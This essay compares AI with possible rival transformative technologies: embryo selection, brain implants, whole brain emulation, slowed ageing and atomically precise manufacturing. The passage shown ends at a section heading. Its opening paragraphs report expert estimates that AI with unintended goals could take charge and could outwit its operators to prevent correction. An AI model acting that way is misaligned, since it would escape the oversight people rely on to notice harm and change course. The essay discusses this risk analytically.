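In the best cases, AI speeds up research as machines sped up manufacturing. Dario Amodei, who advised Karnofsky in 2016 and now runs Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. If the growth loop works even moderately well and people share the proceeds, extreme poverty could end within a generation.

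In the worst cases, people lose control of AI. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, AI systems with goals nobody intended will probably be in charge within a couple of years. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, gave a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, though the survey didn't assume that developers would press ahead as fast as they can.

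Loss of control widens the range of possible outcomes more than an ordinary accident would, because people recover from accidents by noticing the damage and changing course, and a system that could outwit its operators might prevent both. Misuse could also lead to disaster, since expertise that helps a laboratory design a vaccine might help a small group design a weapon.

AI could also make tyranny harder to end. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A government or company that used AI to do all of their work would need the consent of far fewer people, and might keep power for as long as its machines ran. The resources this would take are already concentrated. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026.

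Informed people disagree about whether AI's effect will be good. On the expert panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations will adopt AI slowly and supervise it closely, the best and worst outcomes are both much less likely. Such AI would neither deliver a century of medical progress in a decade nor take over, although people could still misuse it. The panel's experts gave a 65% chance to level 8 and below, which includes this future, so most of the exceptional spread in AI's possible outcomes comes from the other 35%.

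## Could enhanced or copied human minds match AI?

AI might match the industrial revolution because more minds produce more ideas, and the wealth from those ideas pays for still more minds. Cleverer people, or computer copies of people, might start the same loop. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats AI as one of several routes to minds far more capable than ours. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online guide to the book, lists the others as whole brain emulation, improved biology, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Better organisations change how people work together rather than the minds themselves, so they belong with political and cultural change. The other three would add to the world's supply of intelligence much as AI does.

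### Choosing one embryo in ten

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by a tiny amount. Researchers compare the DNA and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the score. Adding up these estimates for a new genome gives a polygenic score, a prediction from genes alone. A clinic can calculate this score from a few cells of an embryo. Parents who have several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can then choose the one with the highest score.

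A short formula gives the average benefit:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × standard deviation of the predictor among siblings

The first term is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. The second term is how much the predictions differ between embryos of the same parents. A useless predictor would rate all the embryos the same, so choosing between them would gain nothing.

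In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom took the second term to be 7.5 IQ points, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, likens this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

Their example assumes a very good predictor. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and the genetic variance among siblings is half the genetic variance in the population. If a predictor explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ, its predictions therefore have a standard deviation among siblings of about 15 × √(*R*²/2) points. To reach 7.5 points, the predictor would have to explain half the variance in IQ.

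### What predictors achieve now

Real predictors are well short of that. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen, estimates that choosing among ten embryos with the best predictor available in 2016 would have gained about 3 IQ points. In September 2026, the American company Nucleus Genomics presented a model that uses about 7 million genetic variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that, by the company's calculations, the highest and lowest of ten embryos would differ by 14.3 points on average. The gain from using the test is only about 7.2 points, because without it parents would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one.

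The table applies the formula to both predictors. The last column uses a standard deviation of 4.65 points, which follows from Nucleus's figures.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain under the 2014 assumptions | Gain with the 2026 predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.1 |

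Nobody has tested these gains on children born after selection. Nucleus checked its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, where it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. The geneticist Sasha Gusev expected less. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he took 14% as the most any such score could explain, simulated 100,000 families, and got a gain of 6 points from ten embryos. For comparison, people who retake an IQ test after a month get a score that differs by 8 points on average. Nucleus's 19% is above Gusev's maximum, possibly because his figure came from short tests, whose noise hides part of the genetic signal. Gusev also thought ten healthy embryos was optimistic for one couple.

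The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening lacked enough evidence of efficacy and safety for clinics to offer it, and that selecting embryos for intelligence was outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, including those about picking the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Scientists are also divided, according to Porneso (2026) in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. Nucleus was still selling its predictions in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

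If the 7.2-point gain is real, it would matter most at the top of the range, where a small rise in the average greatly increases the share of people with very high scores. If every child gained 7.2 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to 0.59%. But only about 3% of American births follow IVF. If all of those parents had ten embryos and chose by predicted IQ, the number of people above 145 in that generation would grow by about a tenth. That might speed up science a little, but it wouldn't change history the way industrialisation did.

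Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone might have significant effects over 50 years, "but likely not drastic ones". They expected far more from combining it with another technology. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), an announcement from the research institute where Shulman had been a fellow, reprints their abstract.

### Several generations in a laboratory

The other technology is eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. It would remove the shortage of embryos, but as the table shows, even a thousand embryos would only double the gain from ten. Its greater importance is that a laboratory could breed several generations without waiting for anyone to be born. Shulman and Bostrom described the procedure, which they called iterated embryo selection, in four steps:

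1. Read the genomes of a number of embryos and pick the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm into a new set of embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are as large as desired.

Under their 2014 assumptions, five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add 57 IQ points in about two and a half years. The 2026 predictor would give 36. The real gain would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation and because a score built from ordinary genomes becomes less reliable as the genomes become more unusual. Still, EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations. According to *SRG 4*, another part of the guide to *Superintelligence*, genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member is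 cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Such a society could plausibly be as large a change as transformative AI.

The bottleneck is the second step, growing eggs or sperm from stem cells. In 2016, Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from eggs they had grown this way. Human cells have been much harder to work with. In 2025, a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them. About 9% developed for about six days, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it wouldn't provide eggs in bulk. Forecasters on the website Metaculus once gave 2036 as their median date for the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm, according to the EA Forum. Even after a first birth, repeated selection would need the conversion to work in every round without adding errors.

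Using the procedure on people would also raise problems that don't arise with mice. To avoid inbreeding, breeders would need many donors, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raise them, which might put off most couples. In surveys, only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although approval of IVF rose sharply after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2013) called the procedure "in vitro eugenics". One reason to worry about it is that a government could pursue it without waiting for public approval.

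### Waiting for the children to grow up

All of these methods produce children, who would need about 25 years to become researchers. A child whose parents choose an embryo in 2026 will be about 9 when Karnofsky's time window closes in 2036 and might begin a scientific career in the early 2050s. Even if clinics had begun when he published his essays, the oldest children would be 19 at the end of the window. Repeated selection would take longer. If it first worked in 2036, the first scientists born through it would start work around 2062.

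Supporters of enhancement can reply that if AI is dated from the day the ability exists, repeated selection should be dated from the day a laboratory could reliably produce the embryos. This is a good reply, so the 25-year wait alone can't rule out enhancement.

This still doesn't close the gap with AI. An AI system that qualified in 2036 could start work the same day, and people could test its abilities. No one could be sure that embryos with unprecedented genomes would become brilliant, healthy adults until some had grown up. The laboratory methods would also have to be ready by 2036, the year in which forecasters expected the first stem-cell birth of any kind.

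### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface avoids the wait because it works in adults. It reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. The main human trials are meant to restore lost abilities. Elon Musk's company Neuralink first implanted its device in a patient in January 2024, and had treated 12 people with severe paralysis by September 2025. They use it to control computers by thinking about movement. In a trial at the University of California, Davis, electrodes were implanted in 2023 in the brain of a man with motor neurone disease whose speech strangers could no longer understand. A computer turned his attempts to talk into text, with up to 97.5% of words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. He managed about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation.

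This is valuable for patients, but the computer only learned to translate commands that the man's brain still formed for his mouth. To raise someone's intelligence, an implant would have to improve the thinking that comes before the command, and nobody knows which signals would do that. The closest result so far came in 2018, when American researchers recorded activity from the memory centres of eight people with epilepsy, played back patterns that had accompanied successful recall, and improved their scores on memory tests by about 35%. It isn't clear that a healthy memory would improve as much.

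Bostrom doubted that implants had much to offer healthy people. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the hard part is making sense of them. Anyone who wants a computer's help can use a screen without having surgery. Current implants also usually record only up to 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time, as Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), and each electrode thread damages some of the tissue it passes through.

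Musk says a fast enough brain implant would let people merge with AI and keep up with it. If so, most of the extra intelligence would come from the AI, and the implant would just be a faster way to communicate with it. Without AI, there is no known way for an implant to change history on the scale of industrialisation, by 2036 or later.

### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a mind in software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which works the same way internally as the brain it copies, from a simulation, which only gives similar outputs. A language model trained on your diary might write very much like you, but if asked about a childhood memory you had left out, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

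Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out the usual plan in a 2008 roadmap, which has three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice in enough detail to show the connections between neurons.
2. Reconstruction. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice to produce a complete wiring diagram, called a connectome. People then correct its mistakes.
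3. Simulation. A computer runs equations for each neuron and connection, preferably with a virtual body that can see, move and get feedback.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected but not exactly how each one responds. Researchers also have to record activity in living brains and adjust the model's equations until its output matches the recordings.

Reconstruction has improved the most. The first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, appeared in 1986 and cost about $16,500 per neuron at today's prices. Recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. The British funder Wellcome estimated in 2023 that human corrections alone would cost $7–21 billion for a mouse connectome, but in 2025 Google released software that cuts this work about 80-fold. Researchers can also swell brain tissue to many times its size, which makes the connections visible under ordinary light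 microscopes, and they can give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels. Schons, who once found brain emulation absurd, now expects a first mouse connectome to cost between $100 million and a few hundred million.

### From a fly to a human

The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose adult brain researchers have fully mapped. The table shows the gap between a fly brain and a human brain, using estimates by Schons and Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly's data figure is the mouse's figure scaled down by brain volume. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* gives the mouse brain about 10,000 times the volume of the fly's.

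| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest detailed map so far | Whole brain | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | 1 mm³, or less than a millionth of the brain |
| Images of a whole brain | About 100 terabytes | About 1 exabyte (10,000 times as much) | 2–2.8 zettabytes (over 2,000 times as much again) |
| Cost of a wiring diagram | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | Low hundreds of millions for the first | About $100 billion for the first, at current equipment prices |
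| Hardware for a very simple model | A gaming computer | About 20 graphics chips | About 20,000 graphics chips |
| First convincing emulation | 2029–2034, for about $100 million | 2030s, for about $1 billion | Late 2040s, for tens of billions |

The last row is optimistic. Schons warned that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expected the first human model to be pieced together from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality.

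Brain simulations so far are impressive but narrow. In 2024 a team at Berkeley built a model from the fly's complete wiring diagram. When they fed a sugar signal into its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model could reproduce feeding and grooming, but it did not fly, learn or court a mate, and the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere. The same year, a team at Fudan University ran 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of normal speed. This showed that computers can handle that many neurons, but the team had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells.

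The main obstacle now is the lack of recordings of brain activity. The best microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse, 700 times as many, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times as many. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, not even in the worm, partly because it moves too much. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers will have to learn from small animals how wiring determines activity, and then infer the activity of larger brains from their structure. This may work, but nobody has shown that it does.

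Most brain models also leave out learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that they keep the strength of the connections between neurons fixed. A copy of a person with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a memory, let alone carry out a research project. In real brains, connections change over hours and days through chemistry that researchers can't yet observe in detail, because the methods that show individual connections destroy the tissue.

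The field's history is also a reason for caution. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, the European Union put about €1 billion into the Human Brain Project, whose aims grew partly out of a plan to simulate a rodent brain, and several of the original goals proved harder than expected. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen, but that it is probably a few decades away.

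### Why copied people would matter so much

A working emulation could have effects as large as anything people expect from AI. *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) uses the term "digital people" for emulated humans and similar minds descended from them. Training a human scientist takes 25 years, but copying a digital one would take as long as copying a file. The copies could run faster than a biological brain, pause, or work on different versions of the same problem.

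Copying human minds would restart the loop in which more people have more ideas. Karnofsky argued that to set off explosive growth, digital people would need to do only the jobs involved in making more computers, from mining and energy to chip design and manufacturing, because more computers would mean more digital people. He thought the economy might then double every year or even every month, instead of every few decades.

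In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson described in detail a world of emulated human minds. He assumed that emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. Employers would copy the few hundred most productive people in huge numbers, and the copies would compete for work until wages fell to little more than the cost of running them. Hanson guessed that the economy would double every month or so, while his growth model implied that output in the next era might double every two weeks. Ordinary humans would earn almost nothing from work, but those who owned property could become very rich.

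These forecasts depend on cheap copies, but the first ones would be extremely expensive. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips. At 20,000 chips each, the world's entire 2026 stock of about 40 million could run 2,000 emulations. If a chip costs $2 an hour, each emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. To bring that down to $40, computing would have to become 1,000 times cheaper, which takes about 20 years if prices halve every two years. Better software could shorten the wait, but the first emulation would not start an economic explosion by itself.

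It makes sense to count emulation as a rival to AI because the research behind it is largely separate from today's AI research, and so are its risks. A copied person would begin with human values, whereas a trained AI system might have goals that nobody intended. But a digital scientist could also be considered a kind of AI, since it is software that can do everything a human scientist does, and it might well qualify under Karnofsky's detailed definition. Successful emulation could therefore count as both developments.

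### The best and worst cases

Embryo selection has a fairly narrow range of outcomes. At best, the next generation is somewhat healthier and cleverer. At worst, the rich buy advantages for their children that the poor can't afford, or selecting for a popular score turns out to have harmful side effects. These would be serious harms, but a society could notice them and change course while the children were growing up. Repeated selection has a wider range. It might produce people able to cure most diseases, but a government might also use it to breed a ruling class or a generation chosen for obedience. Even then, each step takes decades, and the children might disagree with the people who designed them.

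Digital people could lead to outcomes about as extreme as AI's. In the best case, people could live without disease or ageing, experience virtual worlds and make centuries of scientific progress in a few years. If digital people are conscious, as Karnofsky believes they would be, their well-being matters as much as ours, and there could be vastly more of them. For the same reasons, the worst case is terrible. Whoever controlled the computers could make a million copies of someone, force them all to work and delete those who refused. An owner could also reset a copy to an earlier state whenever it became unhappy, so it could never learn to resist.

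A dictator who became a digital person would never die of old age and could staff the government with loyal copies, which could lead to lock-in. EA Forum's *Digital person* lists the lock-in of values among Karnofsky's reasons for considering the technology transformative. Better values could last just as long, so the possibility of lock-in widens the range of outcomes in both directions.

Extinction is a less obvious danger with digital humans than with AI, because a world full of them would still have human minds in it even if biological people died out. But fast digital researchers could develop weapons, or other forms of AI, before anyone learned to control them.

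### Scores on the four conditions

The scores below are rough judgements that leave out any help from AI. The likelihood column gives the chance that, by 2036, the technology will be able to cause a change as large as the industrial revolution. The timing column shows when large effects might follow.

| Technology | Likelihood | Timing | Size | Spread of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Close to zero, though companies already sell it | 2050s at the earliest | Far too small | Narrow |
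| Repeated selection | About 1% | 2060s or later | Possibly large enough | Wide, but slow to unfold |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Well below 1% | Unknown | Small without AI | Moderate |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% or less | Late 2040s or later | As large as AI's | About as wide as AI's |

Neither enhancing nor copying human minds comes near the 10% probability that Karnofsky gave as his minimum for transformative AI. Brain emulation is the most serious rival because its effects would be as large and as uncertain as AI's, but it is less likely and further off.

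Supporters of brain emulation can make a strong case that the forecast dates mostly reflect a lack of money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The 2026 memo puts annual spending specifically on it in the low tens of millions of dollars, while companies spend hundreds of billions a year on AI. A first human emulation for tens of billions would cost less than that. If governments gave it the priority that the Moon landing had, it might arrive well before the late 2040s.

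Money would help only up to a point. The work has to happen in order, because researchers need a convincing copy of a fly or fish brain to learn which details matter before they scan a mouse, and a convincing copy of a mouse brain before they scan a person. If the first stage ends between 2029 and 2034, as Schons hopes, two to seven years would be left for the mouse and human stages. Preparing tissue takes weeks however many people do it, and a team that discovers it missed a vital molecule can't rescan a brain it has destroyed.

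The time window matters more to emulation than to any other technology in the table. Karnofsky chose 20 years to suit a funder's planning. A 50-year window, closing in 2066, would make emulation a serious candidate if Schons's main estimate of the late 2040s is about right, but not if emulation arrives on his more cautious dates, which begin in the late 2060s. The first children of repeated selection might be starting scientific careers by 2066. AI would also have 30 more years to arrive, so it would become more likely too, and it would probably still come first.

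## Could longer lives, new manufacturing or cheap energy match AI?

Between 1800 and 2000, people came to live far longer, earn far more and use far more energy, though their brains stayed much the same. A development could therefore rival AI without adding to the world's supply of intelligence, for example by slowing ageing, letting people make almost anything from common materials, or supplying energy at very little cost. Karnofsky's list of possible rivals covers all three.

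### How the risk of death rises with age

An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles about every eight years. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this steady multiplication in 1825, and it still holds fairly well in most countries between the ages of about 30 and 90:

risk at age *x* = risk at age 30 × 2^((*x* − 30)/8)

If the annual risk of death at 30 is 0.07%, which is about right for a rich country, it reaches 0.9% at 60, 2.2% at 70 and 5.3% at 80. Half of 30-year-olds would then die before age 81.5.

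Curing a single disease adds little to lifespan because the risk of dying from other causes keeps doubling with age. Suppose a cure prevented a fifth of deaths at every age, roughly cancer's share in the United States. Everyone would then face the risk that someone about two and a half years younger faces now, so they would gain about two and a half years of life. This is close to the 2.83 years that Muehlhauser cited for a universal cancer cure. A treatment that made the risk double more slowly would add much more, because its benefit would grow with age.

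| Change, starting at age 30 | Age by which half have died | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | – |
| A cure for a disease that causes a fifth of deaths | 84 | 2.5 years |
| Half the risk from every cause of death | 89.5 | 8 years |
| Risk doubles every 10 years instead of every 8 | 91 | 10 years |
| Risk doubles every 16 years | 117 | 36 years |

Slowing ageing by a fifth would add more years to life expectancy than halving the risk of death from every cause. Slowing it by half would add about as many years as the world has gained since industrialisation.

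These figures assume that treatment starts at 30 and works for life. If it started at 60, halving the rate of ageing would add about 10 years instead of 36. The last row also applies the formula to ages near 122, the longest life on record, where nobody knows whether it would hold.

If ageing stopped at 30, half of all people would live past 1,000. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey had this kind of future in mind when he said that the first person to live to 1,000 was probably already alive, a remark quoted in National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026).

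### Treatments in human trials

The most ambitious approach in trials is partial reprogramming, which is meant to make old cells work like young ones. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that turn adult mouse cells back into something like embryonic cells. A fully reprogrammed cell would no longer be an eye or liver cell, so researchers try to stop partway, where the cell keeps its type but loses some of the damage of age.

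ER-100, a treatment from the American company Life Biosciences, uses three of the four genes and leaves out the fourth, which can cause cancer. A virus carries them into the eye, where the patient can switch them on by taking the antibiotic doxycycline and off by stopping it. In a 2020 mouse study, the three genes doubled the number of nerve cells that survived damage to the optic nerve and increased nerve regrowth fivefold.

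In April 2026, a doctor in California injected the first patient in a trial of cellular reprogramming, a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, called the trial a landmark. By October, three people had received the treatment. It appeared safe, and two of them showed early signs of better vision, according to Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works. The first phase, which only checks for harm, will eventually include 12 people and may last up to five years.

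Outside scientists mainly worry that the genes might stay slightly active after the drug is withdrawn, and that cells reprogrammed too far could grow into tumours, according to 虎嗅网's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026). Life Biosciences has reported success in primates without publishing peer-reviewed data. It chose the eye partly because doctors can watch it closely and the treatment is unlikely to spread from there. The company is testing one age-related disease at a time and does not expect to treat whole-body ageing soon.

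Other trials use existing drugs. Rapamycin, which prevents the body from rejecting transplanted kidneys, lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth even when they first took it in late middle age. In a 48-week American trial with just over 100 healthy adults, low doses seemed safe but did not reduce deep belly fat, the trial's main outcome. Small trials are also testing senolytics, drugs meant to kill cells that have stopped dividing and inflame the tissue around them. No trial has yet shown that any of these treatments lengthens human life.

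Proving that a treatment extends human life takes a long time because people live so long. The planned trial of the diabetes drug metformin against ageing would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and measure how soon they develop several diseases, rather than how long they live. Blood tests that estimate biological age could give faster answers, but researchers first have to show that a better score leads to a longer life.

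Lack of money is no longer the main obstacle. Altos Labs, which also works on reprogramming, started in 2022 with $3 billion. The whole effort is still smaller than that of AI companies, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, although National Geographic compares the two in scale.

### What longer lives would change

Slower ageing would do enormous good. It would delay cancer, heart disease, dementia and frailty all at once. Age-related diseases cause about two thirds of the world's deaths. People could have second careers and know their great-grandchildren, and skilled scientists could keep working decades longer.

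Slower ageing would have a much smaller effect on wealth. Suppose people now work from 20 to 65 and live to 81.5, so they work for 55% of their lives. If they lived to 117 and worked until 100, they would work for 68% of their lives, and output per person would rise by nearly a quarter, whereas income has risen more than thirtyfold since industrialisation. Of Muehlhauser's six measures, slower ageing could match industrialisation only on life expectancy. Experienced researchers might also produce better ideas, but those ideas would have to speed up growth a great deal to close the gap.

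The main political fear about longer lives is that rulers would stay in power much longer. Francisco Franco's death in 1975 opened the way to democracy in Spain, and Mao's death a year later allowed China to change its economic policy. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150.

Slower ageing could help dictators stay in power longer, but this danger is limited. Most dictatorships already survive the dictator's death, so natural death is a weaker check on them than it seems. A ruler who aged slowly would still need soldiers and officials, any of whom could turn on him. Long-lived voters, judges and company owners might also slow change in free societies, but later generations could respond with term limits and retirement rules. Slower ageing alone could not plausibly cause human extinction.

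### Drexler's nanofactory

Far more of the economy would change if people could build objects with every atom in its intended place. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). He now calls it atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) describes his proposal for a "nanofactory", a machine that could fit on a desk and would work in roughly four steps:

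1. The machine takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.
2. Tiny devices, each much smaller than a cell, grip these molecules and hold them in a chosen position.
3. The devices press the molecules against the unfinished part so that they bond at the right spot.
4. Larger machinery joins the parts into a finished object, following a data file as a 3D printer does.

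In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until they meet by chance. Drexler wanted machines to bring them together deliberately. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they join amino acids in a set order to make proteins. Small machines can also be very fast because their parts travel short distances.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler set targets of over a million operations per second for each device and less than 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes) to build a one-kilogram object. The whole system could double its productive capacity in the same time. At that rate, with enough materials and energy, one factory could become about 400 in a day.

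Factories that copy themselves could have effects on the scale of industrialisation even if the number of workers stayed the same. In the textbook model where workers earn 60% of income, each doubling of machines raises output by 32%, so ten doublings would raise it sixteenfold. Drexler's factories could double ten times in little more than a day. Shortages of land, energy, raw materials and skilled people would slow this down, but the factories could fall far short of his targets and still have effects on that scale.

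### The dispute with Smalley

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he raised two objections to machines that assemble things atom by atom. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control them all, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to one and not come off.

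Drexler replied in a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without holding every atom separately. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, so they can't make most of the materials modern industry uses. Drexler said his later machines would work without water, by mechanically positioning reactive molecules.

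None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that the exchange between Smalley and Drexler had settled the matter. Smalley's objections apply best to a machine that handles loose atoms one at a time, and Drexler himself calls "atom by atom" an inaccurate popular description. But the ribosome, which shows that nature can build soft molecules in water, doesn't prove that people can build stiff, fast machines that work in a vacuum.

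### Two reviews without a verdict

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to look into the question. In four pages of its 2006 report, the council's committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a basis for prediction. Nobody could say what speeds, error rates or energy efficiency such systems would eventually reach. The committee recommended paying for experiments to test the theory. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive because it had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible.

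Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation was brief and relied mainly on conversations with five people. Its author had worked with Drexler at Oxford. The interviewees generally found some form of the technology plausible but disagreed about how to reach it. Drexler preferred to start with soft structures made of DNA or protein and use them to build harder machines. The physicist Richard Jones liked the first stage but saw no clear way to get from soft machines to hard ones. Another physicist, Philip Moriarty, preferred to move atoms with the tip of a microscope.

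They disagreed even more about timing. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who ran a small research group on nanotechnology, thought a decade might be enough with substantial investment and an agreed plan. The other three expected it to take longer. More than a decade has now passed without that investment or an agreed plan, so Drexler and Phoenix's estimate hasn't been tested.

### Snodin's estimate

After about nine months of full-time work, Snodin (2022) gave numerical estimates on this question in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. He considered any technology that uses tiny machinery to make a wide range of excellent products, costs at most $1,000 per kilogram of product, and produces its own weight in goods within three days. These criteria are far less demanding than Drexler's targets.

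Snodin gave estimates that he called "very made up". He put the chance that such a technology is possible at all at 20–70%, and his median date for its arrival, if it is possible, was 2110. He gave a 1–2% chance that it would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. If that chance is spread evenly over the years, it comes to about 1% by the end of 2036.

He expected a long wait mainly because progress had been slow. He guessed that researchers had come about 10% of the way in 35 years, which at a constant pace would leave more than 300 years to go. A median of 2110 therefore assumes that progress will speed up a lot. He thought a large, well-directed project might speed it up that much, since hardly anyone had tried and perhaps $10–100 million a year was going to work aimed at the goal. The first steps also have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to pay for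 them.

### What researchers have built since

One of the projects Snodin mentioned has since made real progress. CBN Nano Technologies, a company backed by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, can now put small groups of atoms where it wants them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues built patterns of carbon on silicon at about −269°C (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026).

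A scanning tunnelling microscope usually moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The Canadian team instead moved a flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on another surface. Each molecule serves as both a probe and a tool, and has a pair of carbon atoms at its end under an iodine cap. The operators remove the cap with a voltage and line the molecule up with two reactive spots on the chip. They then bring the surfaces closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a picture after each one, until the carbon pair bonds to the chip and stays there.

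The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. It also joined new pairs to earlier ones to make chains of four atoms, a first step away from a flat surface. The four steps in one eight-atom pattern succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so the chance of completing all four without a mistake was about 70%.

The same company can also remove atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's first tool left carbon behind in only 54% of attempts on bare silicon, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at about −196°C, which is much easier to maintain. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and could sometimes pick up a stray atom that an earlier step had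 left behind.

This answers part of Smalley's objection, because a molecular tool can hold a reactive fragment, bond it to a chosen place and let go. But a nanofactory is still extremely far away. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Even if each device placed a million atoms per second, building a kilogram in 10,000 seconds would take 5 million billion devices working at once, and nobody has built a device that could make another one. Errors are also a problem, because at a success rate of 97% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is less than one in a trillion.

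Other recent news concerns more modest goals. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that positions individual molecules to create new materials. In China, the physicist Song Fengqi forecast a wave of industrial growth in "atomic-scale manufacturing" within ten years, giving better chips, sensors and optical materials as examples (高, 2026, *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*). That growth could easily happen without bringing a nanofactory any closer.

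### A wide range of outcomes and no clear date

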